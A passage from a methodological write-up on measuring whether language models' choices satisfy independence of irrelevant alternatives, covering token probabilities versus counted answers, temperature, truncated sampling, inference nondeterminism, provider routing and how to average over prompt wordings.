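Using beliefs instead of choices had the greatest advantage in very small samples. With one reply per price, the average estimate was −0.468 from beliefs and −8.754 from choices, compared with a full-sample value of −0.463. By 100 replies per price, both methods gave almost exactly the right average.

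The result should carry over to tests of IIA. Sun and Zhang show that, in large samples, beliefs are at least as precise for any smooth function of the probabilities, and the log odds are smooth as long as neither probability is zero. But when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, the saving was only about sixfold, not twentyfold.

Asking for one-word answers would be simpler, because the pivot would always come first, but it changed the choices when Sun and Zhang tried it. With the rest of the design unchanged, the demand curve became steeper, with more shares close to 0% or 100%. Results from a test that asks for a single letter may therefore not hold when the same model writes a sentence first.

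### Answers that follow reasoning

The saving nearly disappears when the model reasons its way to a firm decision before the pivot. Suppose that of ten reasoning traces, six end with A at a token probability of 0.99 and four end with B at 0.99. A's choice probability is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

A single reasoning trace, however, gives a token probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. Almost all the randomness is in the reasoning, and the token probability captures only what remains after it. The variance is 0.240 for sampled choices and 0.230 for token probabilities, so using token probabilities reduces the number of runs needed by only about 4%.

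Sun and Zhang's proof still holds here, since the average belief over many traces is 0.598. But reading the choice probability from a single trace can be misleading. Suppose adding C has no effect, and an experimenter reads one trace from each menu. The two traces will end at different options 48% of the time, and the log odds will then appear to shift by 9.2 nats, more than eight times the shift in the microwave oven experiment.

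The order of averaging and taking log odds also matters. In the ten traces above, the average of the log odds is 0.92 nats, but the log odds of the average probability are 0.40 nats. Experimenters should average the probabilities before computing the log odds, because the odds in the definition of IIA are those of the model's overall choices.

Token probabilities can still be useful when a model reasons before answering. If A's token probability were 0.80 after six reasoning traces and 0.30 after four others, A's choice probability would still be 0.60, but the token probabilities would have a quarter of the variance of the choices. A small pilot can show whether a model's token probabilities are worth recording. If nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, counting answers is enough.

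Another response is to switch reasoning off, as Wasson and colleagues did for all five of their models because they could not extract token probabilities after deliberation. They acknowledge that models have reached different conclusions when allowed to elaborate first. Sun and Zhang raise a similar concern that asking for the decision before the explanation may skip the points where the reasoning would have branched. Results obtained without reasoning may therefore not apply to a shopping assistant that deliberates before it buys.

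### Asking the model for a number

Sun and Zhang also tested the third method by asking for the percentage chance of buying Pampers, Huggies or neither, using the same descriptions and prices. The answers had little relation to the model's choices. The model almost always chose Pampers when it was cheaper than Huggies, and generally chose it less often as its price rose further. The stated probability of choosing Pampers stayed between about 42% and 49% across the price range.

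This is a serious problem for tests of IIA. If stated numbers can fail to reflect the effect of a large price change, they can also fail to reflect the effect of a decoy.

Rounding in stated probabilities could also create false effects. Suppose a model is indifferent between A and B and states only multiples of 5%. With two options, it gives each 50%. If it gives an added decoy 5%, the remaining 95% can't be split evenly in multiples of 5%. It might give 50%, 45% and 5%, which would shift the log odds of A over B by 0.11 nats through rounding alone.

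Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, reach a more favourable conclusion about stated probabilities in medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate session asked them to choose an action. If the stated probability contained all the relevant information the model used, also knowing its action should not have helped predict the true diagnosis. It did help, but only slightly for the strongest models.

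The two findings are compatible, because a model could be good at judging facts about the world and poor at predicting its own choices. Yamin and colleagues tested the former by asking about a patient's condition, while Sun and Zhang tested the latter. Sun and Zhang's result is more relevant to choices from menus, although it comes from a single product category and an older model.

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models for the attraction, compromise and similarity effects, and for the repulsion effect, in which a decoy makes choosers less likely to pick the option it resembles. The study used what the paper calls "semantic choice probability prompts", so its main evidence consists of probabilities that the models stated, which affects how we should read the results. All four effects appeared, although the overall pattern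 differed somewhat from that of humans.

This is good evidence that added options change the numbers GPT models give when asked about their choices, but weaker evidence that the choices change. Xie and colleagues also found that the models' suggestions and lists of pros and cons depended on context, which helps because a suggestion is closer to a choice than a percentage is. But they published the work as a one-page abstract without effect sizes, so we can't compare the shifts with those from token probabilities or counted answers. Running the same menus with counted answers would show whether the stated effects also appear in the models' choices.

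### Which models expose token probabilities

Access to token probabilities has become harder for the most capable commercial models. This is roughly the position for models that researchers are likely to consider:

| Provider | Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
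| Google | Gemini 3 series | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available in early 2026; later reports conflict |
| Anthropic | Claude | No, as of early 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning version | Yes, as of early 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2, non-thinking mode | Yes, as of early 2026 |
| Open weights | Llama 4 and others that researchers run themselves | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |

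The early 2026 entries come from Wasson and colleagues, who queried their models between January and April. They left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide token probabilities.

Users can get token probabilities from OpenAI's models only if they can turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow that setting. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, neither do GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning text, so outsiders can't examine where the traces diverge.

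Requests for token probabilities can fail even when they are permitted. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the sampled token but gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but not from its smaller version. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that the probabilities came back empty when the reply had to follow a fixed data format.

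An experimenter who can see only the sampled token's probability can still find the probabilities of both A and B when the reply is a bare label, by repeating the call until each has come up. This should take only a few calls if the pair is nearly tied.

Google has restricted access to token probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them as a new feature of Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025. Later, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why the feature had stopped working, and was told that the change was intentional and that the 3.x models no longer return the probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had lost them on 2.5 as well.

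For most leading commercial models, counting sampled answers is the only practical way to measure choice probabilities. With open-weight models, researchers can also sample a reasoning trace, read the full probability distribution at the answer token, and repeat the process with and without option C on the menu.

Some specialised products return a probability with each option, so users don't have to search the tokens for it. Jev, the decision model that Rajput and colleagues tested, does this, and Sun and Zhang see it as a sign that such outputs are becoming more common. The user then has to decide how to turn the probabilities into choices. A program will choose at the stated rates if it draws options at random in proportion to their probabilities, but not if it always takes the most probable one.

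## Temperature, truncated sampling and variation between identical calls

Decoding settings control how software turns a language model's probabilities into an answer. They can enlarge a violation, hide it, or create one in a model that would otherwise have none. Even with the same settings, two identical calls can give different answers.

### What temperature does to the odds

As the softmax formula shows, temperature (here written t) divides the log odds when the answer is a single token. The shift caused by adding C is therefore

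shift at temperature t = (shift at t = 1)/t

Temperature affects the size of a violation but not whether IIA holds exactly, because a shift of zero stays zero at any t. Halving the temperature doubles the shift, so the same model would score worse on Buchanan and Foster's index. The formula also lets us compare results from different temperatures. For example, a shift of 0.6 nats at t = 0.7 corresponds to 0.42 nats at t = 1.

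Regularity differs because it concerns A's probability, not a ratio. A model might give A and B equal logits when they are the only options, but give A a logit 0.5 above B's and 1 above C's when C is added.

| Temperature | P(A) from two options | P(A) from three options | Odds shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

IIA fails in every row, but regularity fails only in the first two and stops failing at about t = 1.04. With the same model and the same menus, one researcher could report a large violation of regularity and another could report none, because they used different temperatures. A high enough temperature will remove any violation of regularity, because it pushes each option's share towards a half in a menu of two and a third in a menu of three.

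In greedy decoding (t = 0), the software takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one at random. Adding C then has a visible effect on A and B only if it changes which option ranks first. Like the fish-and-steak rule, greedy decoding can therefore miss a large shift, and it can also exaggerate a tiny one. In an example from Sun and Zhang, a price cut raises the probability of choosing Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51, which changes the greedy choice even though the log odds rise by only 0.08 nats.

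Experimenters limited to greedy decoding can still get a finer measure if the options have prices. They can raise B's price in small steps and note the price at which the model switches to A, once with C on the menu and once without. If the two switching prices differ, C has changed the odds of the model choosing A over B.

### Violations that decoding creates

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, and discards the rest. Suppose a language model's choices follow the Luce model exactly, with strengths of 0.91 for A and 0.09 for B, and the threshold is 0.9. When A and B are the only options, A reaches the threshold alone, so the software discards B and the language model always answers A.

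Adding C with a strength of 0.02 raises the total strength to 1.02 and lowers A's probability to 0.892, just short of the threshold. The software therefore has to keep B as well, which brings the cumulative probability to 0.98, and it discards C. After rescaling, A has 91% and B has 9%. B's probability has risen from zero to 9% because of an option that the model can never choose. This violates both regularity and IIA, and the violation comes from the truncation rather than the logits.

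Setting top-p below 1 can distort the odds between options by removing unlikely tokens. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by setting top-p to 1, which keeps the whole vocabulary. Top-k sampling, which keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens, can also distort the odds if that number is smaller than the number of options in the menu.

Answers of more than one token cause a different problem. Suppose a model asked to name a drink gives "green tea", "black tea" and "black coffee" equal probability. If each word is one token, the first token is "green" with probability 1/3 and "black" with probability 2/3. Sampling at t = 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 1/5 and 4/5. The probability of "black" then splits evenly between tea and coffee, so black tea ends up with 40% and green tea with 20%. Without black coffee as an option, each tea would have 50%. Adding it shifts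 the log-odds by 0.69 nats in favour of black tea, only because black tea and black coffee share a first word.

The distortion can even change the top choice. If green tea has a strength of 6, black tea 4 and black coffee 3, greedy decoding picks green tea when only the two teas are offered. When coffee is also offered, "black" has a combined strength of 7 against 6 for "green", so greedy decoding picks "black" first and then "tea". Adding coffee switches the model's choice from green tea to black tea, which breaks even the fish-and-steak rule.

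The problem disappears at t = 1, because multiplying the token probabilities gives the model's own probability for the whole answer. Single-token labels also avoid it at other temperatures, provided that only one token counts as each option. For example, if A's probability is divided equally between the tokens "A" and " A", while all of B's is on "B", then options that are equally likely at t = 1 are no longer so at t = 0.5, where B is twice as likely as A.

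### How much spread survives greedy decoding

Identical calls can return different answers even at t = 0, so temperature is not the only source of variation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave language models a list of 300 US airports and asked for the probability that a traveller would fly to each one. Over 20 identical requests for a traveller leaving Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B's answers included 32 different destinations at t = 0.2 and 27 at t = 0. Llama 3.1 8B's answers included 100 at both temperatures.

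These figures are easy to misread because the models were stating probabilities, and one reply can list many destinations. The first reply from the 70B model at t = 0.2 listed 19. Greedy decoding selects the most likely next token in the list, not the most likely airport, so most of the spread would remain even if every reply were identical.

Their temperature sweep supports this reading. Between t = 0.1 and t = 1.0, the average probability of the top destination fell only from 0.176 to 0.149. If temperature had acted directly on the choice between airports, every log-odds gap would have shrunk tenfold and the probability would have fallen far more. A stated distribution therefore can't replace sampled choices in a test of how temperature affects IIA violations.

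Comparing the replies gives better evidence of variation between calls. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a test in which Qwen3 235B produced 80 distinct completions out of 1,000 at temperature zero. It also cites a study of models acting as judges, in which identical requests repeated the next day had an agreement of 0.78.

These figures probably overstate the noise in a test with single-letter answers, because a long reply has more chances to diverge than a one-token answer, and one different token can completely change the rest of the reply. They are more relevant to models that reason before answering.

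### Why identical calls differ

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If we keep only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of these additions for each token.

Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the resulting differences in the last digits of the scores can change the top token when two candidates are close. The same request can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the service.

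Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines attributes this variation mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in the company's *Connectionism* in September 2025, he rejects an older explanation that parallel processors cause the variation by finishing their work in an unpredictable order. In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, he argues that the usual computation rarely depends on which processor finishes first.

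*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a controlled test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the reply diverged from the original at the 58th token. In batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts, and in a mixed batch of 128, it matched the original. The test shows that the batch alone can change a reply, but one prompt is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

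For tests of IIA, noise in the probabilities matters more than noise in the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured the noise in probabilities by running prompts 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts, using four open-weight models and four types of AI chip. The noise grew with batch size but was similar across models and chips. It was largest for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and almost vanished near 0 and 1.

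The larger variation in mid-range probabilities is not a reason to avoid the near-tied focal pairs recommended earlier. Fu and colleagues found that the noise in the logits was about the same at every probability. Near 0 and 1, the softmax shrinks the effect of that noise on the probabilities, but it also shrinks the effect of a real shift.

The noise is usually tiny. About 90% of the token probabilities that Fu and colleagues tracked varied by less than 0.01% over the runs, but roughly 1% varied by 5%. If that means five percentage points, it amounts to 0.2 nats in an evenly split pair, twice the shift that Rajput and colleagues measured when they added a similar label in last place. A single reading from each menu would therefore be a poor basis for claiming an effect the size of theirs.

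### Precision and routing

The number format also matters. Many systems store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the software stores logits of that size in BF16, rounding could turn a shift of 0.05 nats into either 0 or 0.125.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different greedy outputs from the same model, prompt and hardware when they switched between the 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16. Recomputing the final layer in the 32-bit format FP32 whenever the top scores were close raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of chip. This did not help at batch sizes of eight or more, where the errors came from earlier layers.

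Using FP32 throughout is slower but more effective. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With greedy decoding, the accuracy of a small reasoning model on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations in BF16, but almost zero in FP32. Researchers who run open-weight models themselves can choose FP32, but users of hosted models generally have to accept the provider's format.

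Identical calls may not reach the same system. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies, sends each open-weight model's traffic to several providers, which use different number formats. Parikh tested 96 of these provider-and-model combinations by comparing their one-word answers with known profiles. Ninety-two matched the advertised model, but one served Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. Settings also varied by provider. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 providers, on no calls at three, and on 38% at another.

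When calls are routed at random between versions of a model, the pooled choices can violate IIA even if each version satisfies it. Suppose one version has strengths of 4, 1 and 5 for A, B and C, another has 1, 4 and 0, and each receives half the calls. Without C, A and B are each chosen 0.50 of the time. With C on the menu, A averages 0.30 and B 0.45, a shift of 0.41 nats towards B. The crowd in the first section violates IIA for the same reason. The effect is negligible when every version almost never chooses C, which is another advantage of using a decoy that is rarely chosen.

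Providers can also add text that the user never sees. Parikh asked models for today's date without giving it to them, and GPT-5.5 and several others answered correctly, so something between the user and the model had supplied it. An experimenter who runs the small menu on Monday and the large one on Tuesday may therefore unknowingly send prompts that differ in the date as well as the menu.

### When the temperature cannot be set

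Many reasoning models no longer let users choose a temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values produce an error. Users who tested OpenAI's models report in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* that its reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts them when reasoning is off.

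OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model will ignore all three settings. With no error message to reveal the problem, a researcher could request t = 0, receive normal answers and report a temperature that had no effect.

The best course is to leave the setting out, report that the provider's default applied, and estimate the choice probabilities by counting answers. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, also omits the setting for such models and marks their results with an asterisk. Counting answers still tests whether the model, as customers use it, violates IIA, but the size of the shift can't be compared with that of a shift measured at a known temperature.

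Dividing by t would not fix this even if the provider disclosed the default, because the formula applies only to single-token choices. In the earlier example, six of the ten reasoning traces ended firmly with A and four with B. Halving the temperature at the answer token alone would leave A's probability at about 0.60. Halving it throughout would also change which reasoning the model writes, with unpredictable effects on the answer. When a model reasons before answering, whether IIA holds exactly can also depend on the temperature.

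The amount of reasoning then becomes the setting to control. Anthropic's default effort level is high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing them at their defaults would mix the effect of the model with the effect of effort. The limit on reply length also needs care, because reasoning counts towards it and a low limit can end the reply before any answer appears. If the model reasons for longer about larger menus, more answers will be missing for those menus, and the missing answers may not be a random selection.

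### Settings for a test

Where the settings are available, the best choice is t = 1 with no truncation and single-token labels. A lower temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, where sampled answers contain less information about the odds. A higher temperature can shift much of the probability to stray tokens. For example, if 100,000 tokens are each 15 logits below two tied labels, they have a combined probability of 1.5% at t = 1 but over 96% at t = 2. With open-weight models, an experimenter can read the logits once and calculate the probabilities at any temperature.

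The next step is to pin the model's version, because an undated name may later refer to a different version. OpenAI lists dated versions of many older models, such as GPT-5.5 of 23 April 2026, but only undated names for its GPT-6 models. Buchanan and Foster mostly used versioned names, but their identifier for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ends in "latest", which could make that result harder to reproduce. Anyone using a routing service should also fix the provider and turn off automatic fallbacks, as Parikh did for the audit.

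The hardware and load can change even when the model version is fixed, so the experimenter should interleave the menus by sending each small menu and its larger counterpart close together, in random order. If the log odds drift by 0.3 nats over a day, a study that runs all the small menus in the morning and all the large ones in the evening will show a shift of about that size. Interleaving spreads the drift over both conditions.

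The experimenter should also run the small menu twice, as though the two copies were different conditions. Since the menus are identical, any gap between them must come from sampling or run-to-run noise. With 400 sampled answers per copy and an evenly split pair, sampling alone will usually keep the gap within 0.28 nats. If gaps are often larger than that, they suggest another source of variation. The experimenter can also use this comparison to estimate the noise and subtract it from the measured shift.

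In a study that lasts for weeks, repeating a few fixed menus at regular intervals will show whether the model's preferences are drifting. Parikh's one-word questions offer a quick additional way to check whether the provider has replaced the model. With 40 answers, they identified the correct model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Over periods of weeks to three months, the most frequent answers of 14 models matched on 89% of questions, about the same as between two halves of a single day's answers. This suggests that large changes are uncommon, but a model could keep all its most frequent answers while the log-odds in a near-tied pair moved by several tenths of a nat.

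## Prompt wording and how to average over it

Even with the menu and decoding settings fixed, the same question can be worded in many ways. A prompt variant is a rewording or reformatting that leaves the question's meaning unchanged. A test that uses only one variant may measure a quirk of that wording. Using several helps, but simply averaging their choice probabilities can make a model appear to violate IIA even when it satisfies IIA under every wording.

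### How far meaningless edits move a choice

In an early demonstration, Mohammadi (2025) varied the number of blank lines after a question that asked a language model to choose between two flights. Flight A cost $400 and took seven hours, and flight B cost $650 and took four. With no blank lines, the model strongly preferred A. As Mohammadi added newline characters, the probability of B rose and fell erratically and never settled. The experiment appears in *Human-AI Interaction in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a dissertation with a chapter that began as a 2024 working paper.

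The current version of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) repeats the work with newer models. Four open-weight models choose between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Mohammadi reads the probabilities of the two labels directly, so the results contain no sampling noise. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593, a shift of 2.0 nats in log-odds. Adding four zero-width spaces, which are invisible, raised the probability for Meta's Muse Glimmer from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding a fifth lowered it to 0.500.

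Rounding may explain part of the second result. Muse Glimmer's three probabilities correspond to log odds of −0.25, 0.125 and 0, all multiples of 0.125, which matches the BF16 rounding described in the previous section. But rounding of that size can't explain Gemma's shift of 2 nats.

Mohammadi points out that repeating the same question won't reveal sensitivity to its wording, because every repetition draws from the same distribution. The estimate can be very precise and still apply to only that wording.

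When one option is clearly better, wording rarely changes the choice. In ten of Mohammadi's sixteen flight questions, one flight was better on one attribute and no worse on the other, and all four models gave it a probability above 0.9. The log odds can still vary widely in one-sided cases. When the number of blank lines after the question in the main example was changed, Gemma 4 31B's log odds for the cheaper flight ranged over 5.2 nats, although its probability never rose above 0.001.

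Some studies find that wording matters less. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models what they would protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Paraphrasing the 262 questions produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the subject first. This result is an average across questions, so increases on some could cancel decreases on others.

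Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects stated preferences more than the prompt does. On a scale where 0 means two distributions are identical, changing the prompt moved the distributions by 0.13 to 0.33, while switching between sizes of Llama moved them by 0.36 to 0.50. But a test of IIA compares a model with itself, and a wording effect smaller than the difference between two models can still be larger than the effect of adding an option.

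### Effects that depend on the wording

Wording also affects how much the odds move when another part of the question changes. In Mohammadi's main example, raising the cheaper flight's price by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log odds of choosing it by 3.25 nats. After ten small wording edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at", the same price increase lowered them by 2.50 nats.

The direction of an effect can also depend on the rest of the prompt's wording. Writing "only $200" instead of "$200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then tested this change in all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits. The word "only" raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248, with an average effect of −0.01 nats. A test of a single wording could therefore have shown an effect in either direction.

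Buchanan and Foster repeated their IIA test on seven open-weight models with two alternative prompts, a compact table and a set of neutral sentences. On the index where 1 means no shift in the odds, Qwen 3 14B scored 0.32 with the original prompt, 0.45 with the table and 0.48 with the sentences. In a single comparison, those scores would correspond to shifts of about 1.7, 1.2 and 1.2 nats. No model reached 1 with any prompt, and Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score with all three. The finding that a worse portfolio shifts the odds therefore held under all three prompts, but the size of the shift depended on the wording.

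*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked for features of good prompts in a related setting, where models grade answers. It coded 50 prompts on six features, including length, syntax and choice of verb, and found that none consistently made different models agree more. Agreement between judges is not the same as accurate measurement of choices, but the result gives little hope of identifying one best wording in advance. The alternative is to use many wordings and average the results.

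### How averaging creates a false violation

Suppose that under wording 1 a model's strengths for A, B and C are 9, 1 and 10, and under wording 2 they are 1, 9 and nearly 0. Half the questions use each wording.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1, two options | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Wording 2, two options | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
| Average, two options | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Wording 1, three options | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
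| Wording 2, three options | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average, three options | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.25 |

The odds of A against B are 9 to 1 under wording 1 and 1 to 9 under wording 2, with or without C, so the language model follows the Luce model under each wording. But when the probabilities are averaged over the two wordings, A and B each get 0.50 without C, while A gets 0.275 and B gets 0.475 with C. The log odds therefore appear to shift by 0.55 nats towards B when C is added. This shows that an average of Luce choosers can violate IIA.

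A little algebra shows when this happens. For each wording k, let w(k) be its share of the questions, b(k) the probability of B, and r(k) the odds of A against B. Since A's probability is r(k) × b(k),

pooled odds = (sum of w(k) × b(k) × r(k)) / (sum of w(k) × b(k))

The pooled odds are an average of the odds r(k) under each wording, weighted by B's probability b(k). If the model satisfies IIA under each wording, adding C leaves every r(k) unchanged but multiplies b(k) by 1 − c(k), where c(k) is C's probability under that wording. In the example, C halves B's probability under wording 1 and doesn't change it under wording 2. Wording 1 therefore gets less weight in the larger menu, and the pooled odds fall from 1 to 0.58.

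The false shift occurs only if the wordings differ in the odds of A against B and C takes a larger share under some wordings than others. Using a rarely chosen decoy, as advised earlier, therefore helps here too. If C's share is never above c under any wording, averaging can't shift the log odds by more than −ln(1 − c), which is 0.11 nats when c is 10% and 0.01 nats when c is 1%. Rajput and colleagues measured typical shifts of 0.20 to 0.52 nats even with added options that took at most 0.1% of the probability, whereas averaging Luce choosers could produce a shift of at most 0.001 nats.

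The crowd in the first section and the randomly routed model versions in the previous one violate IIA because they are averages of Luce choosers. Averaging over option orders can cause violations in the same way. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* gives the standard name for such an average, mixed logit, and makes the same point about groups of people.

Researchers who study people have to rule out this explanation indirectly. In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) asked people which of several foods was most similar to a target food, and found that the answers violated IIA. They then tested whether the respondents could all belong to one population. For each of 148 people, they calculated how surprising that person's answers were, given the overall proportions. The gap between the most and least surprising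 people was significantly larger than in simulations of a single population (p = 0.03), but not after they removed one outlier (p = 0.27). They therefore attributed the violations mainly to the sets of foods offered.

This kind of test can miss two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences. If a question splits 50/50 overall, every answer is equally surprising, even if one group nearly always picks A and the other nearly always picks B. Experimenters testing a language model don't need to infer the groups, because they know which wording produced each answer and can repeat each wording as often as they like.

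### Averaging and regularity

Averaging can't create a violation of regularity. If the model satisfies regularity under every wording, then for each wording k,

P(A with C on the menu) ≤ P(A without C)

Multiplying both sides by w(k) and summing over the wordings preserves the inequality, and the two sums are the pooled probabilities. In the example, the pooled probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.275, and that of B falls from 0.50 to 0.475.

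The same holds for random utility, because averaging several probability distributions over rankings gives another probability distribution over rankings. The random utility test in a later section can therefore average over option orders.

The proof requires each wording to have the same weight in both menus. Suppose wording 1 supplies half the answers for the smaller menu but only a fifth for the larger one. B's pooled probability then rises from 0.50 to

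0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.73

which looks like a large violation of regularity. This could happen even if the experimenter asks the same number of questions, because a model may give more unreadable answers to one wording when the menu is longer. Calculating the probabilities within each wording and then giving the wordings equal weight avoids the problem, provided that the missing answers would have been similar to the rest.

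A pooled violation of regularity therefore means that the model violates regularity under at least one wording. But a model can violate regularity under one wording without producing a pooled violation. If adding C raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.58 under one wording and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40 under another, the average falls from 0.50 to 0.49, which is consistent with regularity.

### Averaging the odds shift

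To test IIA, experimenters should calculate the odds shift within each wording and then average the shifts. In the example, the log odds are 2.2 nats under wording 1 and −2.2 nats under wording 2. Adding C changes neither, so both shifts and their average are zero. The average shift is zero for any collection of Luce choosers, however much their strengths differ.

For models that reason before answering, the right order is to average probabilities over the reasoning traces within each wording, take log odds and calculate the shift, and then average the shifts over wordings. Averaging over traces comes first, as advised earlier, because the traces are part of how the model chooses when it gets a particular prompt, whereas the experimenter supplies the wordings.

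Averaging shifts has its own drawback, because near-zero probabilities can dominate the result. Suppose adding C has no effect under 19 of 20 wordings, but under the last one B's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%. That single shift of 4.6 nats makes the average 0.23 nats, even though B's probability, averaged over the 20 wordings, has fallen by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Counting sampled answers makes this worse. If B's probability is 1%, 50 answers have a 61% chance of including no B, which would make the estimated log odds infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count, but the result then depends on the sample size. If every answer is A, the log odds are 4.6 nats with 50 answers and 6.9 with 500.

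It is better to avoid extreme cases from the start, using a separate selection round like the one recommended earlier for focal pairs. The experimenter keeps only wordings that give both A and B a probability of, say, at least 5% in the smaller menu. The results will then apply only to wordings that keep A and B fairly close in probability. The median shift is also worth reporting, because one extreme wording can't move it far.

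Opposite shifts can also cancel in the average. If adding C moves the log odds by 0.5 nats under half the wordings and by −0.5 under the rest, the average shift is zero even though the model violates IIA under every wording. The experimenter should report the spread of the shifts alongside their average.

Pooled probabilities are still useful for some questions, such as how adding a product will change a shop's total sales when its customers phrase their requests in many ways. But they can't show whether the model's odds between A and B changed for any given customer.

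### Treating the wording as the unit of analysis

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Write the wordings before seeing any results, and check that they mean the same thing.
2. Use every wording for both menus.
3. Swap the positions of A and B within each wording, and calculate one odds shift per wording.
4. Average the shifts, and calculate the standard error from how much they vary between wordings.

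Writing the wordings in advance prevents prompt hacking, Mohammadi's term for choosing a wording, deliberately or not, for the result it gives. The swap in step 3 has to happen within each wording because position bias also depends on the prompt. On Buchanan and Foster's identical-portfolio test, where 1 means an even split between the labels, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.80 with the original prompt and 0.17 with the neutral sentences.

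Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, also analyzed each prompt format separately instead of pooling the answers. They asked ten Llama models to choose between gambles and tested whether the models' preferences formed consistent rankings. They showed each pair of gambles in six formats, with the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize written in three ways.

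The number of wordings limits the precision of the average. Suppose the shifts under 20 wordings have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats. The standard error of their average is

0.4/√20 = 0.09 nats

even if the experimenter knows every probability exactly. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.19 nats either side of the average, so a true average shift of 0.1 nats would usually go undetected. More samples per wording would not help.

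Sampling raises this standard error only slightly, from 0.089 to 0.095 nats with 400 answers per wording for each menu and a nearly tied pair. Treating all 8,000 answers to each menu as independent would give 0.03, about a third of the correct figure. That smaller figure would be right only for a claim about those 20 wordings.

For a fixed number of answers, using more wordings with fewer answers to each is usually better. Spreading the same 8,000 answers per menu over 80 wordings, with 100 answers each, would lower the standard error to about 0.055 nats. Reading exact probabilities instead of sampling answers reduces the number of calls, since each wording then needs only one per layout.

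The formula assumes that the wordings are independent draws from the range of wordings that matter. Mohammadi's 1,024 versions all come from ten edits, so many of them are nearly identical, and dividing by √1,024 would greatly exaggerate the precision. Paraphrases written by one language model may also resemble each other more than real users' questions do. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* deals with a similar problem by grouping related questions into families when calculating confidence intervals.

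### Keeping the answer instruction the same

Adding C usually means changing the answer instruction, and it can affect the introduction too. Buchanan and Foster's two-option prompt, for example, begins "You have two options".

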